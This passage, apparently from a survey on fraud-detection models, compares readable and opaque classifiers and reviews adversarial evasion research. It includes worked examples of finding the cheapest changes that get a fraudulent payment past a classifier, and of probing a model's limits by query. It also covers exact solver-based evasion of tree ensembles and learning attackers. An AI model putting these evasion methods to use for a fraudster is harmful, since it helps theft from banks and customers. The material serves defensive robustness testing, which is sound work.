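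Rudin's examples also come from areas where the people being scored adapt less than fraudsters do. Some fraud data suggest that the simplest readable models lose accuracy. In Weber and colleagues' bitcoin data, logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, did much worse than a random forest. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026) compares hand-set threshold rules with boosted trees on a public card dataset. The rules flagged every fraud, but fewer than 5% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent, and their PR-AUC was 0.156, compared with 0.974 for the trees. Neither comparison is a fair test of Rudin's claim, because algorithms can now train readable models that are much more flexible than a weighted sum or a few fixed thresholds.

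### Additive models and constraints

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

Staff can plot f₁ for the amount, f₂ for the hour and so on, and together the plots show the whole model. An extended version adds terms f_jk(x_j, x_k) for some pairs of features, and staff can plot each of these as a heat map.

The explainable boosting machine builds this kind of model out of trees. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) describes how training cycles through the features one at a time, adding a small tree at each turn to make a very small correction. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for the transaction amount add up to a single curve, however many there are. The paper describes the method's accuracy as comparable to that of random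 forests and boosted trees.

In the €500 example, the curve for the amount would be low up to the limit and then jump. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which trained an explainable boosting machine to score financial risk in company records, reports a real curve of this shape. The estimated risk rises sharply once the difference between an invoice and the goods received passes a certain value. An auditor can see from the plot that a dishonest supplier would benefit from keeping the difference just below that value.

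Including pairs of features makes the model harder to read. Thirty features have 435 possible pairs, and a model that includes them all is hardly readable. But without pairs, a model cannot represent, for example, that a late hour matters only when the recipient is new. The features also need meaningful names. One chart in the card fraud paper shows the contributions of inputs called "feature_0011" and "feature_0029", and a fraud analyst could not tell from it whether those contributions made sense.

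A bank can also build its own knowledge into the model, for example with a monotonic constraint, which prevents the score from falling as feature j rises while the others stay the same. The training algorithm for trees can enforce this by rejecting any split that would violate the constraint, so it works in opaque ensembles too. If the feature is the amount, a thief who wants to lower the score by changing it has to take less money. But the three trees above already satisfy this constraint, and their score still drops from 0.79 to 0.0003 when the amount falls by €2. The assumption that fraud risk never falls as the amount rises may also be false, because thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a very small purchase.

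A smoothness penalty deals with the drop more directly. If θ_k is the height of a feature's curve at the k-th of several evenly spaced points, training adds a multiple of

Σ_k (θ_{k+2} − 2θ_{k+1} + θ_k)²

to the error it minimises. The sum is zero for a straight line and large for a sudden step. With a strong enough penalty, payments of €499 and €501 would get similar scores, and a thief would have to go well below the old limit to gain much.

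### What SHAP explanations leave out

Many banks would rather keep the opaque model and explain its scores afterwards. SHAP, the most common method, divides a score among the features:

F(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p,

where φ₀ is the value for a reference payment. To find φ_j, one starts from the reference, switches its features to those of the actual payment one at a time, and notes how much the total changes when feature j switches. Averaging this change over all possible orders gives φ_j.

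Suppose the reference is an €80 payment to a known recipient at noon. The three trees give it −8.2, and they give the €499 payment at 23:00 −8.1. SHAP attributes +0.3 to the new recipient, −0.2 to the hour and exactly 0 to the amount, because €80 and €499 fall on the same side of every cut-off. The calculation is correct, but anyone reading it would conclude that the amount did not matter, even though another €2 would have sent the payment to an analyst. In practice, the reference is usually an average over many payments. The amount would then get a small negative value, which still would not reveal the cut-off.

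Rudin objects that explanations cannot be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Her point applies best to methods that train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are. For tree ensembles, SHAP can calculate its values exactly, so the problem there is coverage, since each set of values describes a single payment. Staff normally look at explanations of payments the model has flagged, so nobody asks for explanations of the payments in a blind spot, which the model has passed.

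Shortening an explanation removes still more information. Wang's system records the five largest SHAP values with each score in a tamper-proof log, so that nobody can later generate several explanations and pick the most convenient. The log protects the record, but five features may not be enough to explain the score. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured feature importance in an isolation forest trained on a public dataset of online card payments, using a method designed for such forests instead of SHAP. The top five features held only about 18% of the total importance, which was spread as widely as it would be across 206 equally important features.

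Ozechi also tested whether explanations remain valid as the data change, by replacing the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measuring how much the model's score moved. Explanations from an earlier model still had some bearing on a retrained model's scores, but they were consistently less faithful to it than new ones. The original model's PR-AUC fell by 46% over four periods, while the share of importance held by its top five features hardly changed, from 18% to 17%, so its steady explanations were not a sign that it was still performing well.

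Averaging explanations over all payments can hide a change in how the model treats fraud. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) tracked monthly SHAP values on simulated card payments. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average profile moved by 0.012 for all payments and by 0.057 for frauds alone. The paper calls this analysis exploratory and notes that a bank cannot calculate the figure for frauds until the labels arrive.

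### Whether readable models fail less often

Making a weakness visible does not remove it, and readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of variants that nearly always occur together. The models performed about equally well on British participants like those in the training data, but their performance varied widely on other participants, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Aggregated features overlap similarly. A seven-day sum and a thirty-day mean often rise together, so a linear fraud model could rely on either one, and the bank could not tell from the printed weights which choice would still predict well next year.

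Some evidence suggests that additive models cope better with gaps in the data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut a connected region out of each of 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. A search algorithm chose regions that made the task progressively harder. An additive model with smooth curves and pairs of features lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). The bank in the €500 example faces a similar problem, because it has to guess what happens just outside its records of fraud.

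But the 40 tasks involved predicting quantities, not detecting fraud. The relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same throughout, and no one was changing their behaviour to get past the model. The additive model also included every pair of features at three levels of detail, which makes it hard to read in full. Its advantage therefore probably came from the smooth shape of its curves. That smoothness came from how the model joins points on each curve, because the researchers set the weight of the smoothness penalty in their formula to zero. If the curves' shape does explain the advantage, a bank could get much of the benefit from the constraint without anyone reading the model.

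Very small models may seem robust only because they use few features. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that a shift that affected more complex models did not affect decision trees of one or two levels. A two-level tree uses at most three features, so it cannot react to a change in any of the others and would miss fraud that showed up only in them.

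Recent work on fraud data does not settle the question, because most studies have tested either readable models or distribution shifts, but not both. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) trained models on 442,905 earlier transactions and tested them on 147,635 later ones. The area under the ROC curve fell by only 0.007 for boosted trees and 0.002 for a neural network that reads sequences, both of which are opaque. The boosted trees that Xu and colleagues tested also performed well when there were many more new accounts, so an opaque model need not be brittle under every shift.

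*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a larger fall, with average precision dropping from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on data from a later period. Illicit transactions became rarer, which alone lowers average precision, but the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the base rate, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853. The approach is called interpretable in the title, but the classifier is a random forest, so the result is weak evidence about models that people can read. A direct test would be to train an explainable boosting machine and a boosted ensemble on the same past fraud and compare how much performance each loses on later fraud of a new kind.

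The bank study by Carminati and colleagues simulated attacks on a simple model, logistic regression, and on a random forest. Attackers who knew nothing about the bank's classifier got 98% to 100% of their frauds past logistic regression, compared with 60% to 63% past the random forest. But logistic regression had caught only 46% of frauds before any attack, compared with 96% for the forest. Because it was already a weak classifier on these data, its failure under attack does not show that readable models are easier to evade.

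Reading a model also has limits that no choice of model removes. Suppose an additive model lowers the fraud score whenever a customer pays from her own phone. The model's plots would show this effect, and an analyst who knows that fraudsters now persuade customers to send the money themselves could question it and have it changed. But the analyst can't learn about that tactic from the plots. And if a new fraud matches ordinary payments on every feature the bank calculates, the plots can't reveal the gap.

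### Whether secrecy protects the bank

One objection is that criminals can read the rules too. Anyone who learned of the €500 limit would know how to avoid it. Rudin replies that if people can game a system once they understand it, the system was probably badly designed. A well-designed credit score, for example, should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy, so publishing the criteria would do no harm. This argument is weaker for fraud, because a thief who sends €499 instead of €501 is still stealing. It does apply where a constraint makes evasion expensive. If a thief can lower the score only by stealing much less, knowing the rule helps him less.

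A bank can read its model without publishing it, but a dishonest employee can remember and pass on a short list of rules more easily than 500 trees, and insiders do commit fraud. Wang describes a scenario, meant to represent documented cases, in which a finance director deleted the alerts about fraudulent payments before anyone else saw them. An opaque model offers limited protection against such leaks, since an employee who can copy the file can let an accomplice test payments on it without understanding the trees.

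Carminati and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy helps, but not enough to rely on. Their attackers evaded the random forest about 60% of the time with no knowledge of it. Partial knowledge made little consistent difference, while complete knowledge raised the rate to 100%. A thief can also learn more about a secret limit each time he tries a payment and sees whether it goes through, although he may lose a stolen card with each attempt.

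Banks can also reveal their limits by explaining their decisions. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a lender might tell a customer that it would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. If a bank stopped a €501 payment, the equivalent explanation would be that a €499 payment would have gone through. Software can generate these explanations as easily for an opaque model as for a readable one, so a bank could reveal a limit to a fraudster before its own staff had noticed it.

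## The view that failures should be searched for by algorithm

A bank can also run this kind of software on its own classifier. The software takes a fraud that the classifier caught and finds the smallest change that would have let the fraud through, so the bank can collect such changes before a fraudster discovers them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, think banks should do this routinely.

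Proponents argue that the average error on past frauds is the wrong measure, because thieves repeat whatever passes. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of frauds in an ordinary test, but a change that costs the thief €10 would get 90% of them through. Once thieves discover that change, the bank's losses depend on the 90% figure. Proponents conclude that testers have to look for the worst case before thieves do. Many of the search algorithms only need to query the model, so they work even when nobody can interpret how it reaches its decisions.

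The idea goes back to research on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) modeled filtering as a game in which the spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change made to it, while the filter's owner loses when the filter makes mistakes. The paper derived the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, then a filter designed to counter that response. It assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption and examined how many test messages a spammer would need to find a way past a filter with nearly the least possible change to a message. For linear classifiers, it proved that this number grows only polynomially with the number of features.

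### The search problem

Let x be the record of a fraud that the classifier caught, s the score and τ the threshold. The search is for a changed record x′ that solves

minimise c(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ τ, x′ ∈ R(x) and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here c is the cost of turning x into x′, ε is the attacker's budget, and R(x) is the set of feasible records the attacker can reach from x by changing mutable features. If no record meets all the conditions, no attack on x within that budget can succeed.

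Early work measured c as a mathematical distance. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used four: the number of features changed, the total size of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest single change. The choice affects the answer, because counting features favours a large change to one feature, while minimising the largest change favours small changes to many.

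Most studies report a success rate, the share of caught frauds for which the search finds a record that passes. This rate is lower than the evasion rate, which also counts frauds that pass unchanged. If a classifier catches 80% of frauds and a search succeeds on 45% of those, the evasion rate is 20% + 0.45 · 80% = 56%.

### A search with two features

Take an invented classifier with two inputs. The first, x₁, is the amount in hundreds of euros, and x₂ is the number of other payments from the account in the previous 24 hours. The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), with

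F(x) = −5 + 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂.

The bank stops payments that score above 0.5, which means F above 0. A thief who controls the account wants to send €600 after four other payments, so F = 1.8 and the score is 0.86. He can lower F by sending less, which costs him the amount he gives up. He can also wait until an earlier payment drops out of the 24-hour count. Each wait costs him, say, €40 because the customer may notice him in the meantime.

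A gradient search repeatedly moves the record in the direction that lowers F fastest, which here means lowering x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. With steps of length 1, the search goes as follows.

| | Amount | Other payments | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €600 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| After one step | €540 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| After two steps | €480 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The last record passes, but an account cannot have 2.4 payments. Rounding up to three gives a score of 0.57, and the bank stops the payment. Rounding down to two gives 0.37, and the payment goes through at a cost of €120 + 2 · €40 = €200.

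This isn't the cheapest way. The count can take only five values between zero and four, so one can check them all.

| Earlier payments that drop out | Cut in the amount needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €300 | €300 |
| 1 | €167 | €207 |
| 2 | €34 | €114 |
| 3 | none | €120 |
| 4 | none | €160 |

The thief's best option is to wait for two payments to drop out and then send €566. The gradient search missed this partly because it treated a change of €100 and a change of one payment as equal distances, although the first costs the thief €100 and the second costs €40.

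The example also shows why a linear classifier's rule can be worked out in few tries, as Lowd and Meek proved. Payments of up to €566 pass after two other payments, and payments of up to €433 pass after three. Someone who sees only whether a payment passes can find either limit to the nearest euro in about ten tries, by starting with the range from €0 to €1,000 and halving it each time. The two limits determine the straight line that separates payments that pass from those that don't, so about twenty tries reveal the whole rule. With 30 numerical features of similar range, the same method would take about 300 tries. A bank's tester can submit 300 invented payments in a moment, but a thief would have to attempt real ones.

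### Methods and the access they need

| Kind of search | What the searcher must have |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's parameters, and a score that changes smoothly |
| Score-based | The score of any record submitted |
| Decision-based | Only whether each record passes |
| Surrogate | Labelled data similar to the bank's |
| Exact | Every test and leaf value in every tree |

The standard gradient method is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made popular in 2017 for testing image classifiers. Each step is

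x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α · ∇s(x_t) / ‖∇s(x_t)‖ ),

where ∇s lists how fast the score rises with each feature, α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which replaces a record that exceeds the budget with the nearest one that doesn't. With a budget of 1.5 in straight-line distance, the projection would pull the second step in the example back to €510 and 2.8 payments, where F is 0.3 and the search has not yet succeeded. A faster relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It moves every feature by the same amount ε:

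x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)),

where J is the model's error on the record. Both work well on neural networks. On tree ensembles they fail, because the score is flat between cut-offs and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Score-based methods need only the model's output. Zeroth order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one feature slightly and comparing the scores. If a tree's nearest cut-off is at €500, payments of €1,999 and €2,001 get the same score, so the estimated gradient is zero and gives no search direction. Random search works better in flat regions because a big enough jump can cross a cut-off that a small one misses. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, recolours a random square patch of an image and keeps the change if it increases the classifier's error. Columns in a table aren't arranged spatially like pixels,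 so a version for payments would change a few random fields instead.

Decision-based methods manage without the score. HopSkipJump (2020), by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, starts from any record that passes and moves it towards the fraud. In the two-feature example, it might start from a payment of €100 after one other payment. Halving the line between this and the fraud leads to the boundary at €433 and three payments. The algorithm then tries B small random changes u_b around that point and computes

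direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ_b φ_b · u_b,

where φ_b is +1 if the changed record passes and −1 if it doesn't. This average points into the region that passes. The algorithm takes a step that way, moves back towards the fraud until it meets the boundary again, and repeats, usually ending closer to the fraud each time.

This approach uses few queries by the standards of image research, but many for a thief, who risks losing a card with each one. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) that methods which follow the boundary also assume the attacker knows every feature of his own record, including those the bank aggregates from the customer's history.

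With a surrogate model, the attacker can search for weaknesses without querying the real classifier. The attacker applies any of the other methods to the surrogate and submits only the records that fool it. This relies on transfer, the tendency of a record that fools one model to fool another trained for the same task. Labelled fraud data are hard for outsiders to get, so Lunghi and colleagues also consider mimicry, where the attacker copies the statistics of genuine payments. Mimicry needs no labels, because almost any sample of payments is nearly all genuine.

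### Exact search in tree ensembles

A bank that tests its own model can use the strongest method, which finds the smallest change to an input that evades a tree ensemble or proves that none exists. Kantchelian and colleagues first showed that no fast algorithm is likely to do this for every ensemble. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition joins three variables with "or". They turned each condition into a tree that returns +1 if the condition holds and minus the total number of trees if it fails. The sum is positive only if every condition holds, so an algorithm that could quickly find an input with a positive sum for any ensemble could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

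Ensembles trained on real data may be easier than these artificial ones. To search them, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Standard software solves such programs. One variable records whether each test is true and another whether each leaf is active. The €500 example from the discussion of readable models shows how this works. In its first tree, let p_A be 1 if the amount is at most €500, p_K be 1 if the recipient is known, and l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for the leaves worth −1.0, +0.5 and +3.0. Then

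l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1,  l₁ = p_A,  l₂ ≤ p_K,  l₃ ≤ 1 − p_K.

The other two trees add similar constraints and share the same p variables. Where an ensemble has several cut-offs on one feature, extra inequalities keep them consistent, since an amount below €497 must also be below €512. A final inequality requires the starting constant plus the active leaf values to be at or below the threshold, which is 0.405 for a score of 0.60. The solver then minimises the cost of the change.

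For the payment of €501 to a new recipient at 23:00, the program would return a payment of €500. Changing the recipient or choosing an earlier hour would also have changed the classification, but reducing the amount by €1 is a smaller change. The same program can find such a change for an ensemble of hundreds of trees that nobody can read, provided the solver finishes. Kantchelian and colleagues found the running times acceptable on common models.

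*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* describes another advantage. If the solver determines that the program has no solution, no permitted change to that record can evade the model, as the 2019 paper notes. The objective can also be any linear cost rather than a distance. No other method in the table can prove that evasion is impossible, but the proof covers only one fraud at a time and only the changes that the tester allowed.

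On images of handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that it took smaller changes to fool tree ensembles than any other model they compared, including logistic regression and a neural network, even though the ensembles had competitive accuracy. This was surprising because one explanation for the weakness of neural networks had been that they are nearly linear over short distances, and trees are far from linear. However, changes to pixels are weak evidence of how hard it is to change a payment.

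### From images to financial records

Researchers then had to decide what a small change means in a table. An attack on an image should be invisible to a person, and anyone can check that by looking. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, suggested that an expert reading a loan application checks a few important fields, such as income, so an attacker should change the others. They gave each feature a weight vⱼ for its importance and minimised

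L(x + r, t) + λ · ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where r is the change, L measures how far the model is from giving the desired decision t, v ⊙ r multiplies each change by its weight, and λ sets the price of a noticeable change.

The researchers tested the search on neural networks trained on four public credit datasets, after dropping categories without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan. It succeeded on 86% to 97% of applications. DeepFool, a method for images that looks for the nearest evasion, succeeded on nearly all, while FGSM succeeded on between 0% and 59%. The researchers weighted changes to each feature by its correlation with the outcome. The search's weighted changes were smaller than DeepFool's on every dataset, by up to 60%, although its unweighted changes were 1.7 times as large on average. So the search shifted changes into fields that the researchers had marked as unimportant. No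 expert took part, so the test did not show whether an expert would have overlooked those changes.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) studied attacks on boosted trees and imbalanced data in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. Their detailed results come from 1,000 German loan applications, of which they treated the 300 risky ones as fraud. The classifier flagged applications that scored above 0.192. The researchers ran three existing attacks from a public toolbox on 82 risky applications that the classifier had caught, but HopSkipJump, ZOO and an older decision-based method called Boundary Attack all failed every time.

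The attacks failed because the toolbox assumed a threshold of 0.5, not because of anything in the classifier. The toolbox stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, even though the bank in the experiment would still have rejected the application. Many risky applications also start below 0.5 when risky cases are in the minority. A tester who kept the default threshold would have reported that the model was perfectly robust. Once Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded on all 82 applications.

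At first, 87% of the values generated by the corrected HopSkipJump attack were impossible, such as a yes-or-no field with a value between 0 and 1. Cartella and colleagues repaired such values during the search, locked four fields that an applicant could not change, such as age, and penalised changes to the ten fields they assumed a human reviewer would check. The success rate stayed at 100%. Across the 82 applications, the penalty alone cut the number of changes Boundary Attack made to checked fields from 592 to 214. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127 and reversed the decision.

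They also built 44 altered frauds on a surrogate and submitted them to a fraud detection system in production, a test that laboratory studies rarely attempt. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the original frauds and accepted six (14%) without human review, compared with 100% in the laboratory. But they published no details of this system, and the two figures come from different data and models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the surrogate alone.

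### Pricing an attack

Neither of these studies asked what an attack would cost the attacker. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this matters more than whether anyone would notice. It is unclear whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small one, but a fraudster can work out what it costs him. He also gains more from a $2,000 fraud than from a $200 one. They therefore give each attack a utility,

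u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

where g is the gain if the fraud succeeds, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if u is above some margin. The budget then varies with the value of the fraud, as it probably does for real fraudsters.

The search treats possible records as points in a network and links any two that differ in one feature. From the current record, it tries every change to one feature and picks the one that lowers the fraud score most relative to its cost. It repeats this until the record passes. In the two-feature example, this greedy search would have the attacker wait for three payments to drop out, at a cost of €120, which is €6 more than the best solution. On real data, it also usually came close to the minimum cost. The median attack cost no more than the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum because of a few outliers, some of which cost over 100 times the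 minimum.

The researchers ran the search on about 600,000 card transactions from a public competition and let the attacker change three features, with prices that they estimated themselves:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Type of device | $0.10 |
| Domain of the email address | $0.20 |
| Type of payment card | $20 |

With a budget of $10, the attacks succeeded on 45% of the transactions that the models had classified correctly, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network for tabular data. A $10 budget can't pay for a new type of card, so changes worth at most 30 cents were enough. With no limit on cost, the success rate rose to 68%. The neural network did worst, as the attacks could get nearly every transaction past it, at an average profit of $125.

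These figures are strong evidence against relying on features that are cheap to change, but a weaker guide to how much a bank would lose. The undefended models were only about 75% accurate, on a measure where guessing would score 50%, and logistic regression, which resisted best, reached only 62%. The prices are also guesses. Kireev and colleagues reply that a bank needs only a lower limit on the cost of each change, not exact prices, because a model that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers who have to pay more. That is correct, but if the limit is far too low, every model will look too easy to attack to be useful.

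The researchers' results on home loans depend heavily on how they defined gain. The average attack was worth $400,000 to $600,000 because they counted the full loan amount as the attacker's gain. That definition fits an attacker who plans to disappear with the money. An applicant who exaggerates his income and then repays the loan gains much less, and might not find the same attack worthwhile.

### An attacker that learns from each attempt

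All these searches start from one fraud and improve it. Lunghi and colleagues think card thieves face a different problem. A thief can freely choose the amount, time and shop, so he doesn't need an existing fraud to start from. But he can't see most of the aggregated features, and he has a limited number of cards. He wants to quickly find a pattern that works across many cards.

The researchers divided each payment's features into those the attacker controls, those he knows but can't change, and those he doesn't know. Their attacker is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. The network proposes a distribution of values for the features it controls and draws a payment from that distribution. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it fails. The network then shifts the distribution towards values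 that passed. It learns how the features should vary together as well as their averages, because a high amount may pass at a jeweller's but fail at a petrol station.

The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. The researchers compared the learned attacker with mimicry based on a simple statistical model of genuine payments. The figures below give the share of frauds that passed on simulated card payments. Those for the learned attacker are averages from the first fraud onward, so they include its early failures.

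| Target | Features the attacker controls | Best mimicry | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 86% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | All but aggregated, which are unknown | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | All | 90% | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | All but aggregated, which are unknown | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The random forest and the neural network had almost the same recall on ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%, so nobody could have told from the usual test which one would fail against a learned attacker. The neural network let through 97% of that attacker's frauds, even though the attacker could neither see nor change any aggregated feature. The random forest let through 28%, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed. When the attacker controlled every feature, mimicking genuine payments worked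 better than learning, which makes sense because a payment that copies a genuine one in every feature should pass.

Random forests with aggregated features may still be vulnerable. On real card payments, the learned attacker got 64% of frauds past a random forest with half the features hidden from it and another quarter fixed. The publisher of those data had scrambled the features to protect customers, so Lunghi and colleagues assigned them at random to the hidden, fixed and changeable groups. The 64% might therefore depend on changing features that no thief could control in practice. The random forest's strength on the simulated data might also reflect the simple rules that generated the frauds.

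The experimental setup also made the attack easier. Half the payments in each dataset were fraudulent, the attacker learned the result of each attempt immediately, and 4,000 frauds is a large number for one thief. Lunghi and colleagues say the method would need considerable changes before it could threaten a real system, and they offer it as a tool for testers. For that use, the most useful result is the comparison between the two classifiers. A bank choosing between models with the same recall could run an attack like this on both.

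### Attacks that carry over to another model

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether an attack built on a simple model also works on a different one. They used the same scrambled card data, with 284,807 payments and 492 frauds, and applied FGSM to a logistic regression. Moving every feature by 2.2 units cut the model's recall from 92% to 56%. They then submitted 36 successful attacks to a random forest that they had not used in the search, and 34 (94%) passed as legitimate.

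With only 36 attacks, the true transfer rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. That is still high, but it may have little to do with FGSM. The researchers didn't test random changes of the same size, so shifting every feature by 2.2 might have fooled the forest in almost any direction. The two models also learned from the same data, which an outside attacker would not have. Most of the features are scrambled mixtures of the original ones, so nobody knows what payment would produce the altered records. The forest's performance before the attack is unclear, because one table gives its recall as 95% and another shows it catching all 96 frauds.

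Another of their results shows how an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. Recall stopped falling at 56% however large they made the changes. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may move frauds too far from the original data to have any further effect. But a logistic regression has no such limit. Moving each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score changes the sum to

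F(x′) = F(x) − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_p|),

where w₁ to w_p are the weights, so a large enough ε gets any fraud through. One possible explanation is rounding. If the computer rounds the score of a blatant fraud to exactly 1, the calculated error is zero, the gradient is zero too, and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. The frauds that seemed to resist the attack may never have faced it.

### From a record that passes to a blind spot

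A failed search is hard to interpret because, unless the search is exact, the method may be too weak to find failures that exist. FGSM failed on every application in two of Ballet and colleagues' datasets, while DeepFool succeeded on nearly all of them. The Sony team's attacks went from complete failure to complete success after the threshold was corrected. A bank should therefore run several methods before it trusts a model, including at least one that needs no gradient.

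Successful searches also need interpretation, because a fraudulent record that passes the classifier does not necessarily lie in a blind spot. A thief who can alter his payment without limit can evade any classifier by making it identical to a genuine one. Image researchers avoid this difficulty because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. An altered fraudulent payment is also still fraudulent, but the classifier receives only its features, which may now match those of an honest customer's payment.

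A tester can learn more by examining similar payments around each record. If a payment of €500 passes and one of €501 fails, he can repeat the search at other hours, for other recipients and starting from other frauds. In the three-tree example, every payment up to €500 passes whatever the hour or recipient, so the single record belongs to a large region. If the training data contain hardly any genuine payments in that region, it is worth checking.

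An algorithmic search gives a bank a reason to suspect particular kinds of payment, which monitoring could not do. Unlike random review, the search takes no analysts' time until it finds something. Kireev and colleagues' method takes seconds and a few thousand queries per record, so a bank could run it on every fraud from the past year and send analysts only the regions that turn up repeatedly.

An algorithmic search can change only the features it is allowed to change, and it usually starts from frauds the bank has caught. It can turn a stolen-card payment into the same theft with a lower amount, a different device or a later hour. It will not produce a scam in which a caller poses as the bank and talks a customer into moving her savings, unless somebody has already thought of that fraud and added an example to the search.

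## The view that people should be paid to find confident errors

Some researchers argue that organisations should pay people to find cases that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. A bank would offer a reward for any fraud that its classifier confidently passes as legitimate. The idea comes from work on web page classifiers, and nearly all the evidence for it concerns text and images, so it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to payments.

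### Why checking doubtful cases is not enough

An organisation that can check only some of a classifier's decisions usually picks those with the lowest confidence. Most active learning methods, which choose examples for people to label, work this way. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls the errors found by such checks known unknowns. They are near misses, and labelling them helps to fine-tune a model. The most damaging errors are unknown unknowns, which the classifier makes with high confidence, so checking only low-confidence decisions will not find them.

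Checking at random does little better. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and that a classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its figures only work with 95% accuracy.) The share of pages that contain hate speech and pass as harmless is

0.001 · 0.05 = 0.00005, or one page in 20,000.

Someone who inspected 20,000 random pages to find that one would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Inspecting only the pages that passed would avoid these false alarms but hardly shorten the search, because about 95% of all pages pass. Missed frauds are even harder to find among card payments. At the fraud rate of 0.015% that the EBA and ECB report, a classifier with 80% recall misses about one fraud per 33,000 payments.

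### How Beat the Machine works

Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find such misses in two classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, one that detects hate speech and one that detects adult content. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small fees. It took them several attempts to get the rules right.

At first, players submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. Other people the researchers trusted judged what each page contained. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

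The researchers then showed players the classifier's output immediately and let them decide whether to submit the page. Most players now submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled as hate speech, because those are much easier to find than hate speech that it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

Splitting the game into two tasks solved much of this. In one, people looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged.

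The last change made the reward grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers. A player earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong with almost 100% confidence, and less if it was wrong with 75% confidence. A player also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier labeled correctly with only 60% confidence.

For comparison, students inspected a stratified sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. This is a stronger comparison than a random sample because it includes many more doubtful cases.

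| Errors per 100 pages | Hate speech | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sample, inspected by students | 9 | 16 |
| Submitted by players | 27 | more than 25 |

The classifier was fully confident in a quarter of the errors that players found, whereas most errors in the stratified sample had scores near the threshold.

The two rows measure different things, though. Players could try many pages and submit only the promising ones, while the students' figure counts every page they looked at. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many errors each method finds per hour of work.

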